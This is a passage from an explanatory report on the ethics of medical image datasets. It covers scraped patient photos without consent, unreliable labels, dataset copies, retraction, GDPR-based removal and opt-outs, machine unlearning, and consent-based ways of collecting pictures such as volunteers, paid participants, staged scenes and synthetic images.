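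The dataset lacked consent and had unreliable labels because nothing linked the pictures to the children. Without that link, nobody could confirm a diagnosis or ask for permission. If Piosenka had written to the families, he could have asked about both.

However, consent doesn't make a label accurate. Hospital committees waived individual consent for the large chest X-ray collections MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert. Software extracted many of their labels from medical reports, so the labels can be wrong, but the hospitals knew whose X-rays they were, and staff can check the labels against the records. A parent can agree to the use of a child's photograph and, without a diagnosis, still be mistaken about the child's condition.

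*Artificial Intelligence‐Based Approaches for Autism Screening Using Facial Images* (2026) describes a smaller, traceable dataset of 162 pictures of 92 children. The pictures were taken from videos recorded with the parents' consent and are linked to study records. The researchers know which pictures show the same child, so they can avoid training and testing a model on the same face. With so few children, though, they can say little about how a model would perform on others.

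Datasets without faces can have the same problem. Gibson and Barnett identified 124 papers that built models from two Kaggle tables of supposed stroke and diabetes patients. The tables contained thousands of duplicated records, and the papers gave conflicting sources for the stroke data, including clinics in Bangladesh and the consultancy McKinsey. In November 2026, Retraction Watch's *Two publishers investigating studies claiming to predict blood type from fingerprints* reported on more than a dozen papers that seem to rely on fingerprint images with no information about blood type.

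Researchers often treated a dataset's popularity as evidence that it was sound. When Gibson and Barnett questioned one paper, an author answered by citing 25 other papers that had used the same data. In July 2026 another preprint justified using the stroke table because more than 100 articles had used it, a figure taken from Barnett's criticism of the table.

### How far does this apply to ERVQA?

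ERVQA's labels are more reliable than those in either face dataset, because its annotators had medical training and wrote questions that could be answered from the picture. For example, a second doctor can look at a photograph and correct a wrong answer about whether an intravenous line is in place, without knowing the patient's name or history. No expert could check an autism label this way, because a photograph does not show whether someone has autism.

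Some of ERVQA's questions, such as whether a patient is critical, concern more than the photograph shows. For these questions, the two experts who checked the answers had only the same photograph as the annotators, so they could judge whether an answer was reasonable but not whether it was true of the patient.

The image searches are another possible source of error. Google may return a photograph for "stroke patient in hospital" because the article mentions strokes, even if the person shown had something else. This wouldn't matter if the annotators ignored the search phrase, but an answer that assumed the person had had a stroke would have the same weakness as a label in Stroke Faces.

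Ray and colleagues kept the web addresses, so a researcher could sometimes compare an answer with the original news story. Piosenka's dataset gave users no such way to check a diagnosis. But a web address could also reveal the patient's name, so it would be safer for the team to keep the sources private and let an independent reviewer check a sample.

The accuracy argument against scraping is therefore fairly weak for most of ERVQA, though the consent argument is unaffected. Questions about visible things also make real patients less necessary, since a photo of a volunteer with a drip taped to one arm would test just as well whether a model can recognise a drip.

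### How copies lose their documentation

Even a carefully made dataset can become untraceable when people repost it. Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Copycats*, using ISIC, a public archive of skin lesion images. The archive's own datasets take up 38 gigabytes and come with various licences and a request to cite the sources. In May 2024 the team found 640 ISIC-related datasets on Kaggle, totalling 2.35 terabytes, about 60 times as much. Several copies with around 13,000 downloads lacked the original sources or licence information.

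Some copies are useful because people have added outlines of the lesions or cropped the pictures. But copies often keep only the pictures and disease labels, since that is all a user needs to train a model. Without patient numbers, the next user may put one picture of a person in the training set and another in the test set. The model can then score well by recognising the patient instead of the disease. Copies can also introduce mistakes. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues found that a dataset called "ACDC lung" contained pictures of hearts.

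Kaggle gives each dataset a usability score based partly on its documentation. The team found problems even in datasets with full marks. An uploader could fill in the field for a dataset's origin with an answer as vague as "uses internet sources".

Piosenka's dataset had no consent records, but he had disclosed where the pictures came from. *ASD2-TL∗ GTO*, a later paper that used an enlarged version with 3,374 pictures, describes its data as publicly accessible and anonymised, although the pictures showed children's faces. In March 2025, researchers at the Federal University of São Paulo deposited the original pictures, with their own code and results, on the research archive Zenodo as *ASD Detection from Facial Images* (2025).

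Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues recommend permanent storage and identifiers for medical datasets, so that other researchers can find the exact version a paper used. This is good advice for properly collected datasets, but following it would make unethical ones harder to withdraw. An archive could delete the pictures but keep a permanent page with the dataset's name, history and reason for removal. Kaggle tells the uploader why it removed a dataset, but visitors to the Stroke Faces page see only an error message.

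### Who should check?

Kaggle told Retraction Watch that it relies on its users to report where data came from. Springer Nature said its automatic filters could not catch this kind of problem, and that editors and peer reviewers should catch it. Neither approach had worked for the autism dataset, though some reviewers may have rejected papers that nobody heard about.

*Data Governance Lessons From an Unvalidated Dataset* (Dominy, 2026) reports a stricter proposal from Felix Ritchie, a data governance researcher in Bristol, who wants a register of validated, ethical datasets and would have journals refuse papers that use anything else. That would give researchers a strong reason to check their data, but it could also shut out small, properly collected datasets whose makers cannot afford certification. An easier first step would be for journals to ask who made the diagnoses and who gave consent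 or waived it, since researchers using Piosenka's pictures or Stroke Faces could not have answered either question.

### What retraction does for the people shown

Retraction helps the children most directly when the paper printed their faces. PLOS One and Wiley removed those pictures from their own pages. Removing whole papers also makes the dataset less attractive to researchers who want publications. But journals can't control copies of the dataset on other people's computers or models already trained on it.

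Removing a paper cannot fully withdraw it from circulation. PLOS One no longer offers the two removed articles under a Creative Commons licence, but people who already have a copy can keep using it under that licence, which is irrevocable. The database ProQuest still shows the abstract of a removed *Scientific Reports* paper below its retraction notice, including the claim of 91.33% accuracy. The abstract does not expose any child, but it may mislead a parent or doctor who reads no further.

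Retracted findings can also remain in review articles. In October 2026 Wiley added a *Notification* (2026) to a review of AI methods for diagnosing autism, because several papers it cited on facial images had since been retracted. The journal decided that the review's overall conclusions still held. Gibson and Barnett found that 86 reviews had cited the papers based on the two Kaggle tables, and Barnett warned that few readers go back to the original data.

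Removing a paper also makes it harder for the families to find out how researchers used a picture. Publishers could reduce this problem by naming the dataset and its known copies in every notice, which would also warn researchers who had downloaded the data. PLOS One, Elsevier and MDPI did not do this.

None of the notices from PLOS One, *Scientific Reports*, Frontiers or Wiley mentions any attempt to tell the families. The publishers would have had trouble reaching them, since the dataset does not identify the children.

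## Can people get their pictures removed from a dataset?

Ray and colleagues promised an opt-out for ERVQA, and many other dataset makers offer to remove pictures on request. There are other ways to keep a picture out of a dataset or remove it later, but publishers and copyright owners control some of them, and most work only after somebody has copied the picture.

| Mechanism | Who can use it | When it acts |
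|---|---|---|
| Instructions to scrapers, such as robots.txt | The website's owner | When a program visits the site |
| Copyright complaint | The rights holder | After copying or publication |
| Removal form | Anyone the dataset's makers accept | After release, in most cases |
| Removal from search results | A person whose name brings up the page | After the page is online |
| Rights to object and to erasure | The person shown, where the GDPR applies | While a controller holds the data |

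### Instructions to scrapers

A newspaper can use robots.txt to keep automated visitors away from its whole site, or attach a similar instruction to a single picture. Neither removes copies that people have already made. CommonPool's makers took their links from copies of the web dating from 2014 to 2022, before many sites began to restrict AI scrapers in 2023.

Each CommonPool user has to download the pictures themselves. Hong and colleagues found that the download program ignored robots.txt, the file where a website sets rules for crawlers, but followed instructions attached to individual pictures. Those instructions blocked about 51,000 downloads in their sample of 12.8 million entries. A newspaper that wanted to withdraw its archive would therefore have had to label every photograph.

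*Singapore photographer fights AI art scraping threats* (Nanda, 2026) reports that people scraped Cara, a social platform for artists, three times in August 2026, ignoring its "NoAI" tags. The first scraper copied more than 12 million images, then apologised and took the data down. A second put images from Cara on Hugging Face, where they were still available in late August despite many requests to remove them.

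Patients would have no say even if every scraper obeyed these instructions. Paul Renner, the injured baker, cannot edit a newspaper's robots.txt file. The newspaper may block scrapers to protect its income and later sell its archive to an AI company, without asking him about either decision.

### Copyright complaints and search results

A copyright complaint can work well against a site that hosts the pictures, as the Canadian dental journal showed with Stroke Faces, but it works less well against a list of links. When the photographer Robert Kneschke asked LAION to remove his pictures, its lawyers replied that there were "simply no pictures that could be deleted" and demanded money from him, according to PetaPixel's *AI Image Dataset Demands Money from Photographer Who Requested Removal* (2023). Kneschke later sued LAION. LAION still tells rights holders that the research exception allows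 it to use their work.

People in the EU can ask a search engine to stop showing a page in searches for their name, a right that the Court of Justice recognised in 2014. The page stays online, and other searches can still find it. If Google removed the bakery story from the results for "Paul Renner", a researcher who typed "burn patient in hospital" could still find his photograph and add it to a dataset.

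### Lapine's photographs

In September 2022 Lapine, an artist in California, used the search site Have I Been Trained to look for pictures of herself in LAION-5B, a list of more than five billion image links. She uploaded a recent photograph, and the site found two before-and-after photographs of her face. A surgeon had taken them in 2013, and she had signed a form that allowed only private use, according to Ars Technica's *Artist finds private medical record photos in popular AI training data set* (2022). The surgeon died in 2018, and Lapine suspects someone took the pictures from his files. Ars Technica confirmed that the dataset linked to her photographs and found thousands of similar pictures of other patients.

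A friend of Lapine's asked on LAION's chat server how to remove her medical photographs. Romain Beaumont, a LAION engineer, answered that the best way was to ask the website hosting the pictures to take them down, and added, "We are not hosting any of these images." The friend also asked about the copy held by Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. Beaumont suggested distributing a list of unwanted addresses so that companies training models could choose to skip them, but this would have required Lapine to send strangers the links to her photographs.

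LAION had a removal form at the time, but it was for European citizens and covered only pictures linked to a name. The Decoder's *Patient images in LAION datasets are only a sample* describes the second condition slightly more broadly, as a link to identifying details such as a name, phone number or address. Lapine met neither condition. The name requirement excluded people who had kept their names private, and Ars Technica pointed out that face search services could often find those names anyway. Lapine wanted anyone to be able to get a picture removed "without sacrificing personal information".

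LAION has loosened its conditions and now accepts removal requests from people who appear in a picture, whether or not their name is attached. If it can verify the request, it removes the entry from the data it stores and from future releases. It does not act on old releases that people share among themselves. Its privacy policy also has a form for requesting that images be removed.

LAION still presents removal as a right of EU citizens, but because LAION is a German organisation, the GDPR gives people the same rights against it whatever their nationality or place of residence. LAION also claims that a name in a caption is not personal data if the picture does not show the person named. This is hard to reconcile with the GDPR, since a full name can identify someone without a picture.

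The current terms would probably cover Lapine's photographs, although she would still have had to discover for herself that they were in the dataset.

### Objection and erasure under the GDPR

The GDPR gives people a right to object to the use of their data when the controller relies on legitimate interests or a public task. They must give a reason connected with their own situation, and the controller must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), guidance from the French regulator CNIL, gives the example of someone whose compromising photographs are in a dataset.

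The right to erasure applies on six grounds, including a successful objection and unlawful processing. According to CNIL, people who tell a controller that it holds their health data can require deletion if no exception to the GDPR's ban on processing such data applies. If the Munich institute had no valid exception, Renner could therefore have his picture deleted from its dataset without showing harm.

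Researchers can refuse erasure, but only if it would probably make their research impossible or seriously impair it. Deleting one photograph from a set of 300 would hardly do that. If the set is a benchmark, researchers who kept each model's answers could still compare new scores with old ones by recalculating the old scores without the deleted picture.

For the EDPB's *Implementation of the right to erasure by controllers* (2026), 32 regulators collected answers from 764 organisations about how they handle erasure. Most of the organisations had received no erasure requests in the previous two years. Regulators who investigated refusals found them justified overall. But 17 regulators raised concerns about missing or incomplete procedures, and many organisations excluded back-ups from erasure without explaining why.

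Few of the organisations surveyed were research bodies, so the results do not show how dataset makers behave. However, the EDPB notes that small organisations that receive few or no requests are unlikely to have a procedure for handling them, and a university team that has published one dataset fits that description.

Thousands of people objected once the data company Bisnode told them that it held their details, so the lack of requests does not show that people are content. Seven of the regulators in the EDPB's survey found that vulnerable people and their parents or guardians made a disproportionate number of requests. Whoever handles removal requests for hospital pictures should therefore expect some from relatives.

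### Six steps to removal

Suppose the Munich institute has released its dataset and Renner wants his picture out of it completely. He would have to complete six steps.

People can ask for their pictures to be removed only if they know the dataset exists. Researchers announce datasets in papers and on hosting sites, which few people outside research read. A newspaper that published a picture might tell the person in it, but only if the institute that built the dataset had told the newspaper.

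A person who wants a picture removed from a dataset must first find it there. LAION's makers once offered a search website partly to help people do this. The website is no longer available, but people with the technical skill can run the software themselves. Hugging Face works with a tool from Spawning AI that lets people search CommonPool and ask for removal. Hong and colleagues warn that strangers can also use such searches to gather information about someone. If a company keeps its dataset private, nobody outside the company can search it.

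**Renner must show that he is the person in the picture.** The institute may have no record of his name, and CNIL does not expect dataset makers to keep identifying details just to handle requests. People can provide extra information to identify themselves, such as a photograph. If Renner sends his name and a recent selfie, the institute will have more information about him than it had before.

A person who wants a picture removed must get the dataset's makers to act. In 2023 alexjc, a user in the EU, complained about personal data in LAION's datasets in a Hugging Face discussion titled *Legal issue(s)*. alexjc wrote that LAION had ignored earlier messages and that nobody seemed to have processed any removal requests there in over a year. Another user replied that the research exemption applied. Someone with moderation rights closed the discussion and later locked it. This is one person's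 account, but it shows how little a complainant can do without help from a regulator.

The organisation Human Rights Watch had more success. In 2024 it found identifiable photographs of Australian children in LAION-5B, sometimes with the child's name in the caption or web address (Human Rights Watch, 2024). It had already found photographs of Brazilian children. According to Human Rights Watch, LAION later removed the pictures the group had reported, which showed 720 children in all. The group had reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than about 6,000 entries. Many more pictures of children probably remain, but nobody can estimate the total from these results because the group was presumably looking for children.

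Someone who wants a picture fully removed must also get it deleted from the copies that other people have made, and then deal with any models trained on those copies. The institute that released the dataset can do little about either unless it knows who downloaded the dataset.

To see how these obstacles add up, suppose that Renner has a 50% chance of completing each step once he has completed the ones before it. This figure is invented. His chance of completing all six is then

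0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0156

or about 1.6%. Even with an invented 80% at each step, he would succeed only about 26% of the time. For an even chance overall, he would need about 89% at every step.

The real chances differ from step to step, and the chance of learning about the dataset is probably far below 50%. Some patients would also be satisfied with removal from the public version, which takes only the first four steps. Even so, dataset makers should tell people that their pictures are included. If the institute told Renner about the dataset and where to find his picture, he could skip the first two steps. At 50% per step, that would make his chance of complete removal four times as high.

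### What deletion does to links and files

In a link-only release, the makers can delete the entry with the picture's web address and labels. New users will not receive the link, but the picture stays on the newspaper's website and on the computers of people who have already downloaded it.

If the newspaper deletes the photograph instead, the dataset will still contain the opinion that Renner had inhaled smoke and a web address that might include his name. The photograph may also be on other websites. Hong and colleagues found a document showing a US social security number that someone had apparently posted on their own social media account. The link in CommonPool led to a copy on another site, so deleting the original post would not have removed that copy.

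The makers of a hosted dataset can delete its image files, but the hosting site may keep earlier versions, which was one of alexjc's complaints about Hugging Face. Other users may also have posted their own copies, as happened with the autism dataset. The makers may have back-ups, and they may have sent the pictures to a company whose model helped write the questions. The GDPR requires a controller to tell everyone who received the data about an erasure, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

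LAION has tried to deal with existing copies of its LAION-5B dataset. It withdrew the dataset in December 2023, after Stanford researchers reported that it contained links to images of child sexual abuse. After talking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION (2023) stated that the GDPR required the immediate deletion of such data. It released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

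LAION (2024) suggested that people with the old dataset compare it with the new one and delete any entries missing from the new one. The comparison does not show which links led to illegal pictures, because LAION removed tens of millions of other entries at the same time. According to Hugging Face's *Access to this dataset has been disabled*, the site has also disabled at least one copy of the original and directed users to the new version.

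These measures depend on people choosing to clean their copies or on a hosting site noticing the uncleaned ones. The cleaning also mostly covered abuse and other sexual material. Samson and colleagues took all their pictures from Re-LAION-5B and still found recognisable faces, passports and bank cards.

LAION's method would protect people less well in a small dataset. If the institute deleted only Renner's picture from a set of 300, anyone with both versions could see which picture was missing and might guess that he had complained. The institute could make this less obvious by deleting pictures in batches, but it could not hide his among millions of others.

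### Can a model forget a picture?

Deleting a picture from a dataset does not change a model already trained on it. Training spreads the influence of each picture across the model's internal numbers. CNIL wrote in its 2024 guidance that developers generally could not tell which of these numbers corresponded to a particular person.

The most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without the picture. When the GDPR applies to the model, CNIL expects developers to consider this unless it would be disproportionate. It allows them to handle several requests at once. Retraining is realistic for a small model that recognises skin diseases, but a company is unlikely to retrain a large general model because one patient asked.

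Machine unlearning methods are designed to remove the influence of training examples without retraining the whole system. In one method, developers divide the training pictures into groups, train a separate model on each group and combine the models' answers. To delete a picture, they remove it from its group and retrain only that group's model. They can then be sure that the picture no longer influences the answers, but they must divide the pictures before training begins, and accuracy may fall because each model learns from fewer pictures.

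Other methods adjust a finished model, for example by training it to perform worse on the unwanted material. They cost less, but it is harder to check whether they have worked. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested language models that had been adjusted to remove particular texts. With methods designed to preserve the models' other abilities, the models retained about 21% of the unwanted knowledge on average. Compressing the models, which is routinely done to make them cheaper to run, raised the figure to 83%. The experiments used text, so the percentages do not apply directly to medical pictures, but they show that material can remain in a model after it appears to have been removed.

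Companies can also block some of a model's outputs. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* explains how people can ask the company to stop certain personal information from appearing in ChatGPT's responses. This can keep the information from ChatGPT's users, but the model may still contain it. Regulators can require a company to delete the model itself, as the US Federal Trade Commission did in a 2021 settlement with Everalbum, a photo storage company that had used customers' pictures to develop face recognition.

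As of 2026, dataset makers should not promise that removing a picture will also remove its influence from models already trained on it. For most patients, the public picture and its labels are probably a greater risk than membership inference or an image generator that reproduces a training picture. With a benchmark, the last two risks arise only if somebody also trains a model on it.

### The case for an opt-out

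Hong and colleagues argue that an opt-out is not meaningful consent, because it leaves the work to the people shown. They are right, but opt-outs are still useful. Researchers need a way to remove pictures if they have a waiver of consent, if people who gave permission later change their minds, or if they discover that a newspaper published a photograph without permission.

An opt-out also takes little work for a small dataset. ERVQA's team could find and delete one of its few hundred photographs in minutes, while LAION has to search billions of entries. An opt-out also keeps pictures of people who do not mind being included, and lets relatives request removal for patients who have died. For a dataset that is already public, it is better than offering no way to remove pictures.

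### A workable opt-out

The makers should give a contact address that belongs to their institution and that several people check, since students and researchers change jobs. The address should appear in the paper, on the download page and in the dataset's files, so that people who find a copy of the dataset elsewhere can still contact the makers. The makers should accept removal requests from patients, relatives, staff and rights holders.

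People also need a way to check whether they are in the dataset. The makers could let them upload the news photograph and reply only with a yes or no and an entry number, so that the search does not reveal the medical labels. The software should compare whole pictures and delete the upload afterwards. Lapine needed a search that worked with a different photograph of her face, but automating this might require the makers to measure the face of everyone in the dataset. If there are only a few hundred pictures, a member of the team could look through them instead. People who do not want to send a photograph should be able to give the newspaper and date.

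The makers should not ask for an identity document, a diagnosis or a reason. An entry number or the article's address is enough to find the picture. An occasional false request would remove only one picture, whereas a demand for proof could discourage many real patients. If the makers suspect that someone is trying to wreck the dataset with hundreds of requests, they can ask further questions.

The GDPR normally gives controllers one month to respond, with up to two more for complex or numerous requests. A small team could hide the picture within a few days and finish the removal within the month. The team should tell the person what it has deleted and which copies it cannot reach.

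After each removal, the makers should release a new version of the dataset and publicly log the date and the number of entries removed. The log should not include the picture's address or the reason for its removal. The makers must also delete the entry from older versions on the hosting site. Other researchers could then no longer download the exact dataset that an earlier paper used, but they could see from the log that entries had been removed, and the makers could publish recalculated scores.

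The makers need to know who has downloaded the dataset so that they can notify them of removals. CNIL recommends recording downloads and using a licence that requires users to apply later removals to their own copies. The makers could email registered users the numbers of the deleted entries and ask them to confirm that they have deleted those entries from their copies. Some users will ignore the message, and people who obtained the dataset elsewhere will not receive it.

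CNIL also recommends leaving a reasonable time between building a dataset and training a model on it, so that people can object first. The makers of a small hospital dataset could ask the newspapers to forward a message to the patients, then wait a few months before releasing the dataset. If Renner objected during that time, the institute could delete his picture before any outside researcher copied it.

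## How can medical pictures be gathered with permission, and what does it cost?

Researchers who want pictures of patients or hospitals can avoid scraping by asking volunteers, working with a clinic, staging scenes, buying licences or generating artificial pictures. These methods differ in which of the three permissions they can secure.

| Method | Person shown | Rights holder | Ethics committee | Main weakness |
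|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers' own photographs | Yes | Yes, if the volunteer took the picture or the photographer agrees | Yes | Few very ill people |
| Photographs taken in a clinic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Small numbers |
| Recordings of real hospital work | Yes, unless a committee waives consent | Yes | Yes | Hospitals rarely release them |
| Staged scenes | Yes | Yes | Yes, where the rules require it | Nobody is really ill |
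| Licensed agency photographs | Only if the agency has a signed release | Yes | No | Real patients may not have agreed |
| Synthetic pictures | Depends on the pictures used to train the generator | Depends on the same pictures | Depends on the project | Doubtful realism |

### Volunteers who answer an advertisement

Google researchers advertised for people to contribute pictures to the Skin Condition Image Network (SCIN), a dataset of skin, hair and nail problems (Ward, Li and colleagues, 2024, *Crowdsourcing Dermatology Images with Google Search Ads*). They chose 3,000 search terms, such as "hives on skin", similar to the phrases ERVQA's makers typed into Google to find pictures. From March 2023, adults in the United States who searched for one of these terms on a phone might see an advertisement inviting them to contribute.

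People who clicked on it went through an online consent process approved by an ethics committee, then uploaded up to three photographs. The team told them that the pictures would go into an open dataset and that somebody might still identify them, and advised them not to post the same pictures on social media. Workers covered faces, tattoos and other identifying details by hand, and the team dropped any picture that had a near-identical copy online. Most volunteers presumably took the photographs themselves, so copyright is unlikely to be a problem.

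About 657,000 people saw the advertisement, 90,445 clicked on it and 5,749, fewer than 1% of viewers, sent pictures. Even so, the project collected 10,408 usable pictures in 251 days. Nearly 98% of the submissions were genuine. Ward and colleagues do not report the advertising bill, but they used standard tools that anyone can buy. *Rapid Web-Based Recruitment of Patients With Psoriasis* (Holm, Zibert and colleagues, 2023) describes how a Danish team also recruited patients through Google and Facebook advertisements.

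Contact with the volunteers also helped with the labels, because the team could ask about symptoms. One dermatologist with no such details could suggest a diagnosis for 59% of submissions. With three dermatologists and ten details, the figure was 93%. Some of the improvement must come from the extra dermatologists. Someone who scrapes images from the web usually can't ask the patient about symptoms. The labels are still opinions based on photographs, and Ward and colleagues warn against treating them as clinical diagnoses.

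Two-thirds of the volunteers who gave their sex were women, and just over half of those who gave their age were under 40. Google's announcement, *SCIN* (Rao, 2024), describes the dataset as more balanced than similar clinical datasets across the six Fitzpatrick skin types, which are based on how skin reacts to the sun. The balance looks worse on the ten-shade Monk scale, which separates darker tones more finely. Fewer than 1.5% of the people had one of the three darkest shades. Black, Asian and Hispanic Americans were also under-represented. The team had not aimed the advertisements at any group, and it suggests recruiting more widely or seeking out people with darker skin.

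SCIN's method suits rashes that people notice at home. More than half of the volunteers who reported a duration had developed the problem less than a week earlier, and many would never have seen a doctor about it. The method would work badly in an emergency room, where patients are not searching the web and photographs usually show other people who would also have to consent.

### Paying people for their pictures

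Sony AI tried to follow the best available advice on consent when it built the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), a dataset for testing whether AI models work equally well for different people. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes 10,318 pictures of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Everyone signed a consent form, each picture needed a signed copyright agreement, and an ethics committee approved the project.

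The companies that recruited the participants had to pay at least the local minimum wage for their time, and median pay was 12 times that. Participants can withdraw later and keep the money. According to the dataset's documentation, *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), Sony promises to handle withdrawals within 30 days. It then releases a new version of the dataset and emails everyone who downloaded the old one, telling them to delete it. Participants agreed in advance that withdrawal could not undo publications or software that others had already produced with their pictures.

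Sony also published its costs, which few dataset makers do. It paid about $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, or $10.75 each. Only 10,318 were in the first release, so each released picture cost about $30 to collect. Legal advice, quality checks and a data platform added about $450,000, bringing the total to about $74 per released picture. This total excludes the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. The project's leader writes in *FHIBE*, a blog post, that the work took more than three years and was harder than the team had expected.

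Most of that effort went into making the collection large and varied and labelling it in detail, which a hospital benchmark might not need. At $30 a picture, 367 photographs, the number in ERVQA, would cost about $11,000. Hospital scenes would probably cost more than snapshots, and a small team would still have to pay for legal advice, but an ordinary research grant could cover the total.

Sony rejected 5,855 pictures because of problems with the consent or copyright forms. It removed another 3,848 because it suspected that the person submitting them was not the person shown. Some people had apparently taken strangers' photographs from the web to earn the fee. The team then searched by hand for pictures of 400 of the remaining participants and found 14 of these people's photographs online. The participants may have posted the photographs themselves, but the team removed those 14 people anyway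 and estimated that about 3.5% of the participants were doubtful. Payment makes this kind of fraud more tempting, especially when recruiters offer extra for people who are hard to find.

FHIBE is of limited use in medicine. Sony excluded children and any adult whose illness or disability might leave them unable to protect themselves, so it could not have included an unconscious patient. It also hid badges, medical records, whiteboards and lit screens, though a model used on a ward would need to read some of these. Participants had to pass an English test, and residents of four American states, including Illinois and Washington, could not take part. The terms forbid using the pictures to train models, except to detect or reduce bias.

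A dataset's terms of use work only if users respect them. *Excavating "Excavating AI"* (2020) criticises an art project for publicly exhibiting pictures from three research datasets. The people shown had consented to the research, and the terms of all three datasets prohibited redistribution.

### Mpox photographs from Kole Hospital

In *Mpox lesion counting with semantic and instance segmentation methods*, Jiang, McNeil and colleagues (2025) trained models to count mpox lesions, a standard measure of how severe the disease is. They used photographs of patients from Kole Hospital, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and the surrounding area. Every patient had given written consent, and a PCR test, which detects the virus's genetic material, had confirmed every infection. The hospital's partners sent Vanderbilt University in Tennessee only photographs that could not identify anyone, and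 an ethics committee there had approved their use.

The makers of the scraped mpox datasets had neither consent nor test results. The tests matter because even doctors who know the disease make mistakes. *Clinical characterization and placental pathology of mpox infection in hospitalized patients* (Pittman, Martin and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study at the same hospital, reports that staff admitted 244 patients with a clinical diagnosis of mpox between 2007 and 2011, and that PCR confirmed it in 216. Doctors who examined patients in person were therefore apparently wrong in about one case in nine, and a dermatologist checking a photograph from a news site has less information than they did.

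The earlier study also shows how researchers can ask for consent in a very poor area. The consent form included permission for photographs. Parents signed for children, and children aged 12 to 17 also had to agree. Patients received the same treatment whether or not they joined, and the study paid for medicines and food for all mpox patients, which reduced the pressure to take part. Those who returned for a follow-up visit received $20. But the description of the form does not mention software, so a patient who agreed to a photograph in 2007 may not have expected it to be used to train a model.

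Jiang and colleagues had only 66 usable photographs of 18 patients. They left out pictures that were blurred, showed other infections or had lesions too close together to count. All 18 patients had the darkest Fitzpatrick skin type, so the results may not apply to people with lighter skin.

The photographs contained 4,403 lesions, so the models had more examples to learn from than the number of patients suggests. Because the team knew which pictures showed the same person, it could train each type of model on 17 patients and test it on the eighteenth, repeating this until each patient had been used for testing. The five types had median F1 scores between 0.70 and 0.81. More elaborate designs did no better than a simple one, and combining models did not help either. Jiang and colleagues concluded that the shortage of good photographs was probably limiting the models' performance. They have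 not published the pictures, but other researchers can ask for them.

A sexual health clinic in Melbourne had the same shortage. For *Using AI to Differentiate Mpox From Common Skin Lesions* (2024), Soe, Yu and colleagues had 86 mpox pictures from consenting patients, so they added 271 from web searches and 278 from a Kaggle dataset. They didn't need outside pictures of other conditions, because the clinic had been collecting photographs since 2010 and could supply 1,565.

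Because most of the mpox pictures came from the web and all the non-mpox pictures came from the clinic, a model could score well partly by telling the two sources apart. Soe and colleagues found that their best model sometimes used the background instead of the rash. When they cropped the test pictures to the affected skin, it recognised 94% of the mpox pictures, up from 79%. Cropping removes the background but not differences in lighting or picture quality. A team with only a few pictures gathered with consent would do better to keep them for testing, along with pictures of other conditions from the same clinic.

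### Real and staged hospital scenes

Hospitals can also record their own work, if patients and staff agree or an ethics committee waives consent. Zhang, Seenivasan and colleagues (2025) filmed four lung procedures at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore for *Egosurg*, just over five hours in all. An ethics committee approved the work. Four wall-mounted cameras recorded each procedure from the patient's arrival until staff had prepared the room for the next one. Installing and calibrating the cameras took about 30 minutes.

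The filming was therefore fairly simple. Publishing the recordings is harder, because consent to a recording for one research group does not cover a dataset that anyone can download. A hospital that wanted to publish would have to ask patients for separate consent, and more of them would probably refuse. It could instead keep the recordings and test other people's models on its own computers, which would suit a benchmark well.

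Other teams avoid the problem by not using patients. *EgoExOR* (2025), a dataset of operating-theatre recordings, was filmed in a university simulation centre with real tables, lights and anaesthesia machines. Recordings of live surgery would be more realistic, as the paper acknowledges, but hospitals rarely release them.

Friedrich, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Re-enactment for Operating Room Workflow Datasets*, explain how to stage a whole eye operation. A clinical expert first talks the team through the procedure while they write down every action and piece of equipment. The team measures a real operating theatre after hours and builds a copy. Each member practises one role, such as surgeon or cleaner, then watches the person who does that job during live operations. During filming, a director notes every mistake for the team to correct before the next take.

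Six people recorded ten takes of 30 to 44 minutes each. The work mainly took their time, and they needed only one clinical expert instead of a full surgical team. The director's notes also made labelling easier, since the team knew what was supposed to happen and when it had gone wrong. In some takes the actors deliberately made mistakes, such as dropping an instrument, so questions about broken rules have reliable answers and do not embarrass a real nurse.

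The actors were researchers rather than operating theatre staff. The expert thought the final takes closely resembled real operations, but the team has not yet compared them with records of real ones. Friedrich and colleagues argue that people's positions and timing matter more than exact gestures for teaching models the order of events. That is reasonable for an operation in which the patient lies still under a drape, but less convincing for a stroke, since few actors can make one side of the face droop correctly.

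For many of ERVQA's questions, staging would work well and be much simpler than re-enacting an operation. Medical schools already hire actors to play patients in exams, and a team with a simulation ward could photograph dozens of scenes in a day. Staged scenes may be too tidy, so the team should also test its model on a smaller set of real pictures. *Fully Automated Hand Hygiene Monitoring in Operating Room* (2020) divides its data similarly. It uses real hospital video with blurred faces, under a waiver of consent, and adds an hour of staged video with eight people who were not medical staff. It uses the staged video only for training.

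### Licensed photographs

Buying pictures from an agency is probably the quickest lawful way to get a few hundred hospital scenes. The agency can license the copyright, but the licence must cover AI use and let the team share the pictures. The agency usually cannot show what a patient in a news photograph agreed to. Xiang and colleagues note that datasets made from licensed pictures often lack informed consent.

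Stock pictures with signed releases usually show models in staged scenes, while pictures of real patients tend to come without consent. A team that needs real patients could ask the agency to contact the photographer, who may know the hospital or the family, and buy only the pictures for which somebody can confirm consent. The team should ask specifically whether that consent covers use in a dataset.

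### Synthetic pictures

The people in artificial pictures do not exist, but permission still matters because someone has to train the generator on real pictures. Festag made the artificial eyes with a version of Stable Diffusion, which was trained on pictures from LAION's lists, so even a system designed to protect patients can depend on scraping. To secure all three permissions, a team would need a generator trained only on pictures whose subjects and owners had agreed.

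The best evidence on the usefulness of synthetic diagnostic images comes from Folguera-Profitós (2026), a review in *JMIR AI* of 160 studies published between January 2020 and September 2025. Adding synthetic images to real training data improved accuracy by a median of 4.3%. For segmentation, which means outlining an organ or a lesion, the median gain on the standard measure of overlap was only 1.2%. Models trained on synthetic images alone generally did worse than those trained on real ones, with a median fall of 10.2% on the same overlap measure.

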